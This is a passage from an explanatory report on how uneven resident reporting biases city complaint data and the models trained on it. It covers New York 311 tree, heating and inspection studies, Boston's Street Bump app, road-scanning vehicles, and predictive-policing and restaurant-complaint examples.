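The gap between boroughs is less certain. Incidents averaged 1.12 reports in Manhattan and 1.31 in Queens, which seems to contradict the table. This is partly because duplicates had less time to arrive in Manhattan, where half of the inspected incidents were inspected within 2.25 days, compared with 5.5 days in Queens. But adjusting for time only brings the boroughs about level. Liu and colleagues also fitted the model without zero inflation, which gave coefficients of −0.081 for Manhattan and −0.112 for Queens. With these, the same calculation gives 12.0 days for a hazard in Manhattan and 12.4 days for one in Queens.

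Liu and colleagues describe the results of the two models as similar. That is true for incident categories, but the difference between Manhattan and Queens almost vanishes in one of the models, probably because duplicates in Manhattan were few but came quickly. If two-thirds of incidents everywhere cannot attract duplicates, this pattern implies a high reporting rate among the rest. The main model assumes that this share is the same across the city. If it is higher in Manhattan than in Queens, the gap would be different.

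Neither model fits clearly better. The zero-inflated model matches the large number of incidents without duplicate reports, while the plain model fits incidents with many duplicates better. With zero inflation, the gap remains when the 100-day limit is changed or public data is used, and Manhattan's rate ranges from 1.7 to 3.2 times that of Queens. The direction of the gap is therefore fairly well supported, but its size depends on an assumption that the reports cannot confirm.

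### Checking the estimates against storms

Tropical Storm Isaias provided a rare test of the estimated reporting delays in August 2020. The parks department received 15,266 requests in one day instead of the usual 200 or so. Most of the damage happened at about the same time, so the researchers could measure actual reporting delays from noon that day. They sorted the incidents into 30 groups by estimated delay, and the correlation between the groups' average estimated and actual delays was 0.88, where 1 would be perfect. For individual incidents, the correlation was only 0.20.

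Much of that difference is due to chance. Even someone who knew the exact reporting rate could not predict when a neighbor would walk past a particular tree. The estimates are therefore accurate enough to compare groups of incidents but too noisy to show which of two limbs fell first.

The estimated delays were also about the right length but slightly too long, which favors the zero-inflated model, since it estimates short delays. But people may report faster after a storm, when the city asks them to report damage. The test also did not compare boroughs, so the gap between Manhattan and Queens remains uncertain.

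If the estimates are right, the common shortcut of treating few reported incidents per street tree as a sign of under-reporting is misleading. Liu and colleagues found that areas with more reported incidents per tree had slightly lower reporting rates, so the shortcut would tend to send help to the wrong places. A tree count does not account for differences in how often trees break.

### The Bronx reports quickly and waits anyway

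Late reports only partly explain why some boroughs wait longer. For incidents in the highest risk group, Liu and colleagues added up the estimated time to the first report, the time from that report to inspection, and the time from inspection to finished work. The median total was about 2 days in Manhattan and 14 in Queens. If the city had dealt with such incidents equally fast everywhere, those in Manhattan would have waited about twice as long and those in Queens two-fifths as long.

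Residents of the Bronx reported these hazards quickly, but the city was slow to resolve them. Brooklyn had the lowest estimated reporting rate for tree problems overall, but the city took about a day to inspect the most dangerous ones there and about a day to repair them.

Unequal service in the Bronx therefore has a second cause, which correcting for under-reporting cannot remove. Sending crews first to boroughs with slow reporting could even push the Bronx further back. The study does not establish whether the cause is a shortage of crews, where they are based or how the department sets priorities. The evidence for this second cause is firmer than the evidence for the reporting gap, because the department records when it inspects and when it finishes work.

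The right remedy would differ by borough. Liu and colleagues estimate that if inspection and repair were cut to one day each, the Bronx, Queens and Staten Island would be about level with Brooklyn. Matching Manhattan would also require faster reporting. The parks department was considering changes to its inspections in response to the study.

### Income has the opposite association in Chicago

In New York, people in denser, richer, whiter and more educated areas reported tree problems faster. The researchers repeated the analysis with 949,352 requests about potholes, street lights, open hydrants and similar problems, made to Chicago's transportation and water departments from March 2019 to July 2022. One broken traffic light at a busy junction received 162 reports.

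The table shows how the reporting rate changes when an area is one standard deviation higher on a single trait, with the incident's characteristics held constant.

| Trait of the area | New York | Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Population density | +8% | +7% |
| Share of white residents | +6% | 0% |
| Share of Black residents | −4% | −2% |
| Share of Hispanic residents | +3% | +7% |
| Share of college graduates | +4% | −5% |
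| Income per person | +5% | −5% |

Liu and colleagues call the Chicago results largely consistent with New York's. In both cities, people report urgent problems sooner, and reporting speed varies widely between neighborhoods. But the associations with income and education run in opposite directions in the two cities, and the researchers do not try to explain why. The two datasets cover different problems, so the reversal may come from the type of problem rather than the city. Either way, Chicago could not use New York's figures to correct its own pothole counts.

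One advantage of Chicago's data is that the city marks duplicates whether or not it has inspected the problem. However, the merging failures that Chicago's inspector general found can make one pothole with two reports look like two potholes with one report each, which lowers the estimated reporting rate. If the software misses more duplicates in some neighborhoods than in others, part of the pattern in the table could come from record-keeping errors.

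### When duplicates mislead

Cities that log no duplicate reports cannot use the method. New York logs only some of them, which could bias the estimates. If the parks department is more likely to inspect an incident that many people report, the data contain too many such incidents, and every estimated rate is too high. Liu and colleagues think this bias is small because the department decides what to inspect mainly by the type of problem, which the model includes.

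Reports must also be independent of each other. One person who calls five times would look like five people, so the researchers matched callers by name, phone number and email address. Treating all anonymous duplicates as repeat calls did not change the estimates much. People who talk to each other are harder to account for. Tenants with bed bugs may agree that one of them will call, or they may all call on the same day. Either way, the city cannot use later reports to estimate how long the first one took. The method is therefore best suited to public places, where strangers come across the same problem separately.

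Problems of the same type can also differ in ways the city does not record. Suppose 100 potholes on busy streets each attract 0.2 reports a day, and 100 on quiet streets each attract 0.01. If all of them last 20 days, the city hears about 98 of the first group and 18 of the second. If it then tracks each reported pothole for the same length of time, it will estimate an average of 0.17 reports a day, which implies a delay of about six days before the first report. The true average delay on the quiet streets is 100 days. Accounting for risk scores and exact location reduces this error, but the potholes nobody reports are still likely to be those with the lowest reporting rates.

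### Estimating which silent buildings have no heat

Heating failures are private, so they need a different approach. They also matter because heat and hot water make up the largest category of New York's 311 complaints. *Estimating Reporting Bias in 311 Complaint Data* (Boxer, Hong and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1,636,248 of these complaints from October 2010 to May 2018, all from buildings with at least two homes.

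They used a latent-variable model, which estimates something that nobody observed, in this case whether a building had a heating problem during a winter. The model has three parts:

Pr(problem) = σ(w_b · b)

Pr(a household calls, given a problem) = p = σ(w_d · d)

Pr(at least one call, given a problem) = 1 − (1 − p)^u

Here b lists traits of the building, such as its age and boiler, d lists traits of the neighborhood's residents, and u is the number of homes. The weights w_b and w_d come from the data, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability.

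For a building with average traits, the fitted model estimates an 18 percent chance of a problem in a given winter and an 8 percent chance that any given household would call about it. If there is a problem, the chance that someone calls is 27 percent in a building with 4 homes and 96 percent in one with 40. If nobody calls, the estimated chance of a problem drops from 18 percent to 14 percent for the small building and to about 1 percent for the large one.

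To estimate the unknown weights, the researchers started with provisional values and used them to calculate the probability of a problem in each building with no reports. They then recalculated the weights as if those probabilities were correct, and repeated both steps until the results stopped changing. They could test this procedure by generating artificial data with known weights and checking whether the procedure recovered those weights.

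The estimate depends on which traits the model uses to predict heat failures and which it uses to predict calls. The model assumes that the building determines whether the heat fails and that the neighborhood's residents determine whether someone calls. But landlords may neglect boilers more in some neighborhoods than in others, and the extra calls would then look like greater willingness to complain. Boxer and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their finding that high rents went with fewer calls, probably because better managers fix the heat before anyone needs to contact the city.

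They therefore did a second analysis that did not use the buildings' traits and covered only buildings with at least one call. To see whether a building made fewer calls than similar ones, they calculated its calls per home per day of the problem, then ranked it against others of about the same size whose problems lasted about as long. One group, for example, contained buildings with four to seven homes and 8 to 15 days of problems in the winter of 2013.

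| Neighborhoods with more | Chance that a household calls | Calls compared with similar buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Residents aged 70 or over | Lower | Lower |
| Households with children | Lower | Lower |
| Limited English, Asian languages | Lower | Lower |
| Limited English, Spanish | Higher | Lower |
| Black residents | Higher | Higher |

Most of the results agree, so they are less likely to come only from the first model's assumptions. But the second analysis also has a weakness, because it uses the calls to estimate how long each problem lasted. If tenants wait two weeks before calling, their building's problem appears shorter than it was, and its calls per day appear higher. The differences are also small. An increase of one standard deviation in elderly residents lowers a building's rank by less than one percentile point, and the same increase in Black residents raises it by 1.5 points.

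Boxer and colleagues attribute the mixed result for Spanish speakers to the larger buildings they live in, where someone is almost certain to call. This explanation is not fully convincing, since the first model already includes the number of homes. They suggest basing outreach on the second analysis, which implies that neighborhoods with many Spanish speakers also need help with reporting.

Queens did poorly on both measures. Its many small buildings could explain why problems there often produce no call, but Staten Island also has small buildings and had far fewer areas with unexpectedly few calls. Queens was also the slower borough in the main tree analysis, so two quite different methods point to under-reporting there.

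One area of Staten Island shows how a city might use the results. It contains three large buildings with 265 homes in total, all reserved for elderly people. The buildings' structure suggests a high risk of heating problems, yet residents made only 12 calls in eight winters. The model's results don't prove there is a fault, but they are a reason to send an inspector, who could find out in a day whether the heat works.

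The study had no such check. It assumes that every call concerns a real problem and that households decide independently whether to call, although neighbors who have all lost heat have good reason to talk to each other. Boxer and colleagues warn against applying their findings to other cities or types of complaint.

### Adding inspectors' ratings

A city can also observe conditions directly in some places and use the results to interpret reports elsewhere. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* does this with New York's inspection ratings for streets, parks, rodents, food establishments and consumer businesses. A graph neural network is a model that learns about each point in a network partly from its neighbors. Here the points are census tracts, small areas with a few thousand residents each.

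The researchers needed ratings that did not depend on complaints. Rodent inspectors visit some buildings because of a report and others as they work through whole blocks, but the records do not show which visits were which. So the researchers kept only inspections from tracts where many took place in the same week, which suggested a scheduled round.

The model predicts a rating r for each tract and type of problem. It then estimates the probability of a report as

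Pr(report) = σ(α·r + θ·X)

where X describes the tract's residents. In tracts with inspections, r is known, so the data show how reports depend on conditions and how they depend on residents. In tracts without inspections, the model applies the same α and θ to its predicted rating. Without any ratings, the model would face the benchmark problem again.

The researchers trained the model on 18 months of data and compared its predictions with ratings from the following six months, repeating this for 13 overlapping periods. They also trained versions that used only one source.

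| Data used for training | Correlation with later ratings | Correlation with later reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reports and ratings | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Ratings only | 0.52 | – |
| Reports only | 0.10 | 0.54 |

The version trained only on reports predicted reports best but was nearly useless for predicting actual conditions, so a city that chose a model by how well it forecast next month's complaints would choose the wrong one.

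The table also shows that the reports added almost nothing once the ratings were available. The study presents combining reports and ratings as its main advance, and this did help for rodents when the researchers removed most of the ratings. For the other four types, reports had little relation to conditions, so they could not make up for missing inspections. This evidence suggests that a city with money for either a better model or more inspections would usually do better to choose inspections.

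The study's finding that richer neighborhoods report more readily comes from looking at income alone, and its similar results for education and white population also come from looking at one trait at a time. When the researchers included all the traits together, education was still associated with more reporting, but income and white population were associated with less. In the tree study, by contrast, when several traits were included together, income and white population were associated with faster reporting and education with slower. Richer areas tend to be more educated, so neither dataset separates income from education well. A city can use such results to find neighborhoods that under-report, but not to determine which trait is responsible.

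For the 134 types of problem without ratings, such as broken elevators and missed garbage collections, the model uses the average α and θ from the five types with ratings. This improved predictions in a simulation, but the researchers had generated the simulated data with related reporting behavior across types, and real behavior may vary more. In New York, areas with more Black residents were slower to report damaged trees, but the heating study found them more likely to report a cold apartment, so an average of the two would be wrong for both.

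## Do phone sensors and road cameras remove the bias?

Inspections find problems that nobody reported, but inspectors are expensive. A phone on a dashboard or a camera on a truck can check streets for much less money, and neither depends on a resident complaining. But someone still has to drive down the street, and the device has to recognize the problem.

### How Street Bump turned jolts into repairs

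The best-known attempt is Street Bump, a smartphone app that recorded jolts as its user drove around Boston. According to Carrera, Guerin and Thorp in *By the People, for the People*, it grew out of a device that a team at Worcester Polytechnic Institute began building in 2003 to map motorboat wakes in Venice. The institute adapted the device to potholes in 2006. Carrera proposed a phone version to Boston in 2009, when phones had begun to include GPS and an accelerometer, a sensor that measures changes in motion.

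The designers released their first Android prototype in 2010. The City of Boston's *Street Bump* dates the trial version to 2011 and reports that it confirmed phones were sensitive enough to detect road problems. The same year, the city opened a $25,000 contest for the best way to distinguish potholes from other bumps. It announced three winners in July 2012 and released an iPhone version the same day.

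The iPhone version registered a bump if the car was going faster than 5 miles per hour and the phone measured a vertical acceleration of at least 0.4 times the acceleration due to gravity. It then sent the car's location, speed and direction to a server, along with about one second of accelerometer readings (Brisimi, Cassandras and colleagues, 2016, *Sensing and Classifying Roadway Obstacles in Smart Cities*).

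A jolt can come from a pothole, but also from a speed bump, train tracks or the driver picking up the phone. The city knew where its speed bumps and tracks were, so it could exclude them by location. To classify the rest, Brisimi and colleagues trained software on 813 bumps that city experts had labeled by watching video from the cars. About 59 percent of these were "actionable", meaning potholes or sunken manhole covers.

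The best version found almost half of the actionable bumps when the researchers let it wrongly flag 20 percent of the harmless ones. In this dataset, it would flag about 240 of the 480 actionable bumps and miss the rest. It would also flag 67 of the 333 harmless ones, so most of its flags would be right.

The researchers also ranked bumps by how irregular the vibration was, since a flat manhole cover produces a smoother wave than a pothole. Of the 100 top-ranked bumps, 88 were actionable. The app was therefore better at finding some places worth a visit than at counting a neighborhood's potholes. City officials reported false positive rates of 5 percent and "under 10%", but these rates don't show how many defects the app missed.

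The city sent inspectors to places where numerous users had recorded a bump, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Mapping Speed Bumps from Your Mobile* (2014). This helps filter out bumps recorded when phones are dropped, but it favors streets with many app users. Suppose that phones running the app pass one pothole an average of six times a week and an identical one twice a week, at random times, and that half of the passes register a bump.

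| | Street with more app users | Street with fewer app users |
|---|---|---|
| Average passes per week | 6 | 2 |
| Average bumps recorded per week | 3 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one bump in a week | 95% | 63% |
| Chance of at least three bumps in a week | 58% | 8% |

If the city waits for three recorded bumps before it sends an inspector, a threefold difference in app use becomes a sevenfold difference in the chance of an inspection that week. Nobody in this example decides whether to complain, yet the result resembles a queue that ranks potholes by number of reports.

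The benchmark problem can also return. The iPhone version sent data about bumps, so a street with no bumps on the city's map could be smooth or could be one where nobody had used the app. A record of every trip would distinguish the two cases, because the city could divide the bumps on each street by the number of passes. The designers' Android version did display trips as tracks on a map.

### Did the app send crews to richer neighborhoods?

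Street Bump became famous mainly as an example of biased data. According to CRN's *MIT Professor*, Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher, warned in a February 2013 talk that wealthy areas with young residents might get more road repairs because more people there owned smartphones. In *The Hidden Biases in Big Data*, Crawford (2013) called this a "signal problem" and noted that smartphone ownership among older Americans could be as low as 16 percent. She also wrote that Boston's Office of New Urban Mechanics, the city hall team behind the app, knew about the problem and was working with academics on it.

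Later speakers and writers described the predicted bias as something that had happened. In April 2014 John Podesta, a senior adviser to President Obama, told an audience in Berkeley that the app had "wound up systematically directing city services to wealthier neighbourhoods", as quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Big Data not without class* (2014). He said that Boston had then adjusted the app. Rampton (2014) reported the same account for Reuters, and Gent, in *Beware of the gaps in Big Data*, wrote that the system had reported a disproportionate number of potholes in wealthier neighborhoods. Harford (2014) was more careful, writing that the app would favor young, affluent areas if "left to its own devices".

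A month after Podesta's speech, the White House's *Big Data* (2014) instead described the skew as something that "could" have happened and praised Boston for preventing it. The developers had noticed the risk before the launch, so they first gave the app to city road inspectors, who cover all parts of Boston equally, and added data from the public later. This account came entirely from an interview with James Solomon, the project's former manager.

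Solomon had a reason to present the project well, but earlier evidence supports his account of who drove with the app. Before Crawford's talk, Moskowitz (2012) reported in the *Boston Globe* article *App shows jarring role of cast-metal covers in Boston* that 25 municipal employees were testing the app and that the city had asked them to turn it on whenever they drove. In 2013, Carrera and colleagues wrote that they had always meant the app mainly for city vehicles and that city staff were still the main users of the iPhone version.

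The phrase "before the launch" oversimplifies the timing. Android users could download prototypes from 2010, and the city released the iPhone app five months before the *Globe* described the employees' test. The public's share of the driving in later years is also unclear. McNevin (2014), in *Boston is Becoming a "Smart City" with ENG Support*, mentioned "many citizens" among the users, and Brisimi and colleagues wrote that citizens drove most of the vehicles, but neither gave a number.

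The claim about skewed repairs appears to be an inference from smartphone ownership. Podesta cited no count of repairs by neighborhood, and neither the White House report nor the city's account contains one. Measuring the effect would have required comparing repairs in richer and poorer areas before and after the app was introduced, and knowing how many defects each area had.

The claim that inspectors covered the city equally is also unverified, because nobody published their routes. Boston's crews logged slightly more sidewalk problems on their own initiative in whiter neighborhoods, so city employees may not look everywhere equally. There is good evidence that city staff supplied most of the early data, but it does not show that the data covered Boston evenly.

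Even a badly skewed app would have had limited influence on pothole repairs at first. City crews and contractors usually found potholes themselves, and the city learned of only one in six from residents, according to PhoneArena's *Street Bump reports potholes with your accelerometer*. The risk Crawford described would have grown if Boston had replaced those crews with the public's phones.

### Manhole covers caused more bumps than potholes

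The app did correct one mistake. Residents complained mostly about potholes, but the city's data showed that sunken manhole covers caused more bumps, with a ratio of four to one by the city's account. Chris Osgood, who co-chaired New Urban Mechanics, gave similar figures in 2014. He said that sunken castings (manhole covers, grates and other metal lids, with their rims) caused 35 percent of the bumps and potholes caused 8 percent.

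In 2012, Moskowitz reported a ratio of about eight to one, based on the first 100,000 bumps. In 2014, the White House report gave the total as only 36,992, so the two totals probably measure different things, perhaps bumps before and after removing false alarms. The same problem was more common in both sources, but the exact ratio is uncertain.

The ratio also depends on how long each defect lasts. Boston patches about 20,000 potholes a year, according to Crawford. If each stayed open for five days, about 270 would be open on an average day. A bad casting can stay in the road for years, so 2,000 of them would outnumber the open potholes by about seven to one, even though the city patches ten times that many potholes a year. The app therefore measured what drivers feel on a typical day, which helps make streets smoother but does not show which defect occurs more often.

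The number of bumps that phones record does not measure harm either. Castings, such as manhole covers, rarely damage tires and axles as badly as the worst potholes do, although they can be dangerous for cyclists. Drivers also steer around potholes they can see, and phones do not detect a pothole that everyone avoids.

City inspectors had already begun to suspect castings, but nobody knew how many of the estimated 50,000 or more were out of line. Utility companies own the castings and the three feet of pavement around them, so Boston needed the companies to make the repairs. It used the app's data to make a deal with them. Companies that wanted to dig up streets on mild days after November 15 had to repair a certain number of castings each year. They had repaired about 175 by December 2012 and, by the city's account, eventually repaired 1,250 of the worst.

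This finding did not require a representative sample of drivers. If castings cause more bumps than potholes do throughout Boston, 25 employees could discover that by driving almost anywhere in the city. Identifying the neighborhood with the worst castings is harder, because the answer would depend on where those employees drove.

### What residents and cameras noticed in Jamaica Plain

Cameras can find defects too small to jolt a car. Data-Smart City Solutions' *When Residents and Algorithms See Different Problems* compares resident reports with a vehicle survey in Jamaica Plain, a Boston neighborhood. Residents made 187,408 reports to 311 over 14 years. A vehicle from the company Cyvl, carrying cameras and laser scanners, recorded 4,856 pavement defects. Of 1,000 sampled reports, 79 had a detected defect within 50 meters.

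Part of the mismatch arises because the two sources describe different problems. Cracks made up 64 percent of the detections, and most of the rest were weathered pavement and old patches. Residents asked for 13,896 pothole repairs, reported 5,790 problems with signs, and complained about parking and trash. An engineer needs to know about a thin crack because it can become a pothole, but few residents would call about one.

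The scan and the reports also cover different periods. The vehicle recorded the streets at one time, so it could not have captured a pothole that someone reported ten years earlier and a crew filled the same week. A test of whether residents overlook defects would have to compare the scan with pavement reports from the surrounding weeks.

The 50-meter rule can also match a complaint about a parked car with a crack half a block away. The rule is so loose that the low match rate is hard to explain. A circle with a radius of 50 meters covers about 7,850 square meters, so circles around all 4,856 defects would have a combined area of 38 square kilometers, more than three times the size of Jamaica Plain. If the defects were scattered at random, about 96 percent of reports would have one within 50 meters by chance.

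The detections may have been concentrated on a few streets, but the article describes a vehicle that drives every street. Or the matching may have used further criteria or contained an error. Until someone explains the low rate, it is not good evidence that residents and cameras notice different things, although the lists of defects make that likely.

The article also states that 99 percent of the detections had no resident's report. This figure seems to come from dividing the 79 matches by the 4,856 detections, but the sample left out more than 99 percent of the reports. If 7.9 percent of all reports had a detection nearby, there would be about 14,800 such reports, or three for every detection. The comparison therefore does not show how many defects residents missed.

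The article's other figures show how much a new reporting method can change the data. After Boston launched a redesigned 311 app in August 2015, requests from Jamaica Plain rose by 234.5 percent, compared with 82.3 percent for the whole city. Quality-of-life complaints rose from 6,363 to 44,737, and parking enforcement rose from less than 1 percent of reports to 17 percent.

The article attributes Jamaica Plain's larger increase to its younger and more educated population. This is plausible but untested, because the article compares only one neighborhood with the city as a whole. It also does not establish whether the periods before and after the launch were equally long, but unequal periods would affect both growth rates, so they would not easily explain why Jamaica Plain's was so much higher. A model that treated the extra reports as extra problems would wrongly indicate that the neighborhood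 had suddenly deteriorated. A camera survey would avoid this error if its routes and methods stayed the same.

### Who chooses the routes in 2026?

Many local governments now put the sensors on their own vehicles. More than 500 municipalities have worked with the German company vialytics since 2018, according to The Philadelphia Citizen. City workers place their work phones on the dashboard, and software looks for potholes, damaged street signs and other problems as they drive.

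When city vehicles carry the phones, the workers' jobs determine the routes. A street sweeper that covers every street on a schedule gives the city a fairly even sample. A car that takes inspectors to complaints mostly sees streets near complaints, so its camera would reproduce the bias in the complaints. A city can check for this by recording where the phones have been, which also lets it distinguish a street where a vehicle found nothing from one that still needs a visit. Parked cars, snow or darkness can still hide defects from a passing vehicle.

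Atlanta officials credit AI with helping to cut downtown potholes by 60 percent, according to 95.5 WSB's *Atlanta says AI is helping cut downtown potholes by 60%* (2026). The figure covers only downtown, so it does not show whether roads improved elsewhere in the city. A fair test would also check whether the city had moved crews downtown from other areas, and compare the change downtown with that on streets where the city did not use the technology.

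In April 2026, Dallas began testing cameras on bulk trash trucks, according to TechSpot's *Dallas garbage trucks are using AI cameras to flag code violations* (2026). The software looks for possible code violations at houses and gives each flagged property a "blight score" from 1 to 4, which helps determine which cases city staff review first. By September 1 it had flagged more than 21,000 properties, and the city had sent about 1,800 courtesy notices after staff review, according to Popular AI's *Dallas AI blight score* (2026). That is roughly one notice for every twelve flagged properties, but this ratio doesn't measure the software's error rate, because some flags may still have been waiting for review.

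The trash routes determine which homes the cameras pass, so a property that the trucks do not serve may never get a score. Finding a pothole helps drivers, but in Dallas a homeowner may have to pay for repairs when a camera finds a broken fence. If the trucks pass some neighborhoods more often, residents there could face more enforcement rather than get more service. An earlier briefing to the city council discussed using high scores to decide where to concentrate enforcement staff, which would add to this effect.

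Carmakers offer road data that cities don't need their own vehicles to collect. Mercedes-Benz shares anonymized data from its cars to map road problems in Europe, according to Indian Autos Blog's *Mercedes-Benz Uses Car Data to Map Road Issues in Europe* (2026). But the cars' drivers choose the routes, so Crawford's objection applies again, and more strongly, because far fewer people own a Mercedes than a smartphone. The bias is probably small on main roads, where people from many neighborhoods drive, but it could be large on residential side streets, which outsiders have little reason to use.

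If the carmaker also supplies the number of times its cars passed along each street, a city can adjust for differences in traffic between streets, as it could have with Street Bump. It cannot adjust for streets where none of the cars passed, so it would have to send its own vehicle there. A city that already runs scheduled sweepers or garbage trucks would usually have fewer gaps if it equipped those first than if it relied on private cars.

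Better routes would not help with problems that sensors cannot detect from the street, such as a cold radiator in an apartment. If a city shifts its inspectors toward problems that cameras flag, it may find more of the potholes that poorer residents don't report, but have fewer inspectors for the homes those residents do call about.

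## What does a model learn when it is trained on reports?

Cameras and inspectors record the state of a street whether or not anyone complains about it. A city without such records may train a model on past reports to predict where the next broken boilers or fallen tree limbs will be. The model's labels, the answers it learns to reproduce, are then reports rather than incidents.

Suppose that residents report only real problems. The chance that the city receives a report about a block in a given month is then

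Pr(report) = Pr(incident) × Pr(report, given an incident)

The last factor is how likely residents are to report a problem. Block A in the table has twice the risk of block B, but its residents are less likely to report.

| | Block A | Block B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an incident | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Reporting propensity | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Chance of a report | 0.09 | 0.12 |

A model that learns these reports perfectly ranks B above A, although A has the higher risk. The order reverses whenever the ratio between the blocks' reporting rates is larger than the ratio between their risks. Here B's reporting rate is 2.7 times A's (0.8 against 0.3), while A's risk is twice B's (0.30 against 0.15). If residents of both blocks reported 30 percent of incidents, the model would underestimate the risk in both but still rank A first. A department that needs only a ranking can therefore tolerate a lot of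 under-reporting, as long as it is even across the city.

Some simulations assume the same reporting probability in every neighborhood, so they cannot produce the reversal in the table. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which simulates police deployment in Baltimore, makes this assumption and lists it among its limitations.

Propensity can also be the product of several steps. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) notes that a crime enters police data only if someone reports it and an officer then records it. The paper cites research on Kensington, where middle-class people tended to report crimes and have them recorded. Police often rejected reports from the white working class, and racially mixed communities were less willing to report. If 60 percent of victims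 report and the police record half of those reports, the propensity is 0.3.

### Later reports contain the same error

Developers usually test a model on data they withheld during training. Suppose the withheld month covers 1,000 blocks like A and 1,000 like B. The first group has 300 incidents and 90 reports, and the second has 150 incidents and 120 reports. A model that predicts 0.09 reports per block for the first group and 0.12 for the second matches the report totals exactly.

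A model that predicted the true risks, 0.30 and 0.15, would appear to overestimate A's risk more than threefold. Its average squared error against the reports would be 0.116, compared with 0.094 for the other model. A city that chose by this test would reject the model that ranks the blocks correctly, and a larger test would make the city more confident in that choice. New York's graph neural network had this weakness when it was trained on reports alone.

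Extra inputs don't solve the problem either. If the developers add residents' age, language and income, the model can predict more accurately who will report, which improves its test score but not its estimates of conditions on the blocks.

The city needs some labels that do not depend on reports. Inspecting 100 randomly chosen blocks from each group would find about 30 incidents in the first and 15 in the second, and would almost always rank the two groups correctly.

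### Missing crime reports in a simulated Bogotá

Companies that sell crime prediction software have argued that victims' reports avoid the bias in arrest records, which depend on where the police patrol. PredPol, one of the largest American vendors, said it used no data on arrests, drug offenses or traffic citations. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) describes a simulation that tested whether using victims' reports is enough to prevent bias, with a model that no police force used.

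In a 2014 survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, the share of crime victims who had told the police ranged from 13 to 33 percent across the city's 19 urban districts. Researchers generated six years of artificial crimes to match the survey, then removed crimes at random until the share left in each district matched its reporting rate.

The researchers trained a model on about four years of the data. Crimes in the model behave somewhat like earthquakes, with each one raising the chance of another nearby soon afterward. For each of 189 days, the model selected the 50 one-square-kilometer areas with the highest predicted crime as "hot spots" for patrols. The researchers repeated the whole procedure 50 times.

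The model selected about the right number of hot spots in every district when it was trained on all crimes. Trained only on reported crimes, it selected 20.4 percent of the true number in Usaquén and 126.1 percent in Kennedy. The survey's figures imply about 90,000 victims over six months in Usaquén and 141,000 in Kennedy, or 1.6 times as many. About 12,000 of the victims in Usaquén and 40,000 of those in Kennedy would have reported to the police, so Kennedy would appear to have 3.4 times as much crime in the data.

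The next table shows how many crimes per day, on average, a square in the scaled-down simulation needed before the model chose it.

| District | Victims who report | Lowest true crime level of a chosen square |
|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 13% | 0.62 |
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 15% | 0.73 |
| Kennedy | 28% | 0.27 |
| Puente Aranda | 32% | 0.32 |

With complete data, the level of crime at which the model marked a square as a hot spot was about 0.5 in every district that regularly had hot spots. With reported crimes only, a square in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to be marked. A much simpler model, based on a moving average of past crimes, gave similar results.

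Dividing each prediction by the district's reporting propensity brought the number of hot spots per district close to the true number, but the model often chose the wrong squares. Akpinar and colleagues conclude that a full correction would require the propensity in each square, which would mean surveying hundreds of small areas separately.

That conclusion does not quite fit the simulation, in which victims are equally likely to report a crime in every square of a district, so the extra surveys would have produced the same figure. The remaining error comes from chance. Dividing by 0.13 turns each reported crime in Usaquén into almost eight, so a square where two victims happen to report looks far more dangerous than a neighboring square where none do. More years of data would reduce this error if crime patterns stayed the same. In a real city, the likelihood of reporting would also vary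 within districts, and the surveys would help there.

The bias affected both rich and poor districts. Usaquén, one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, has the lowest rate of crime reporting, and Ciudad Bolívar, which has large slums, is also below average. The researchers suggest that Usaquén's rate is low because it has more burglary and theft, which victims may consider less serious. In the United States, victims reported 63 percent of robberies to the police in 2018 but only 38 percent of simple assaults. A model that adds up different crimes will therefore give more weight to places where the common crimes are ones that people report.

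Under-reporting can distort a model's inputs as well as its labels, for instance when a city uses past complaints to predict future violations. A complaint that nobody made appears in the data as a zero, not a blank, so software cannot detect the gap. Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024) found in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness* that standard methods for missing data typically fail in this situation. In their tests on real data, under-reporting usually widened disparities between groups.

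### Restaurant complaints that do not match inspections

People also complain when nothing is wrong, which adds a term to the equation. Let π be the chance that a restaurant has a serious violation, p the chance that a diner reports it, and f the chance that a diner complains about a restaurant without one:

Pr(complaint) = π × p + (1 − π) × f

Two hypothetical restaurants have π = 0.10 and p = 0.2, but f is 0.01 for one and 0.03 for the other. Their chances of a complaint are therefore 0.029 and 0.047. Health inspectors who follow complaints would visit the second about 60 percent more often, although both kitchens are equally safe.

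In Food Safety News (2019), Altenburger and Ho reported that Asian restaurants drew more complaints than other restaurants with the same inspection score, both in New York and in Seattle and King County. They matched more than 77,000 New York inspections with 311 calls about food poisoning, and more than 13,000 Seattle and King County inspections with 152,000 Yelp reviews. They analyzed past records rather than testing a working system, and the article does not give the size of the difference.

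Problems that customers noticed and inspectors missed are unlikely to explain much, because diners see the dining room while most of the risk is in the kitchen. Food poisoning also usually takes days to develop, and people tend to blame the last meal they ate. *Consumer Reviews and Regulation* (2024) supports this view with data from New York, where reviews were informative about the kinds of hygiene diners experience directly but much less informative about the rest.

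Inspection scores are an imperfect measure of cleanliness, however. Ho (2017), in *Equity in the Bureaucracy*, analyzed nearly 60,000 inspections in King County and found that inspectors differ in how strict they are with Asian restaurants, even after accounting for how strict they are in general. If inspectors are too strict with Asian restaurants on average, these restaurants are cleaner than others with the same score, and comparing restaurants with the same score understates the bias in complaints. If inspectors are too lenient with them, the comparison overstates the bias.

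Ho also found that Yelp users are unevenly distributed, so inspections guided by reviews would move away from areas with more minority, immigrant and less educated residents. A health department could make both errors at once, inspecting one Chinese restaurant too often because many reviewers visit it and another too rarely because it is in an immigrant suburb with few reviewers.

One proposed correction is to include each restaurant's cuisine when training the model, so that other inputs do not stand in for it, and then to predict as if every restaurant had the same average mix of cuisines. Altenburger and Ho, in *When Algorithms Import Private Bias into Public Enforcement*, found that this may work poorly when inputs differ greatly between cuisines. For example, if the word "dumpling" appears only in reviews of Asian restaurants, the model cannot learn from other restaurants what the word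 implies about hygiene. Common machine-learning techniques made the problem worse.

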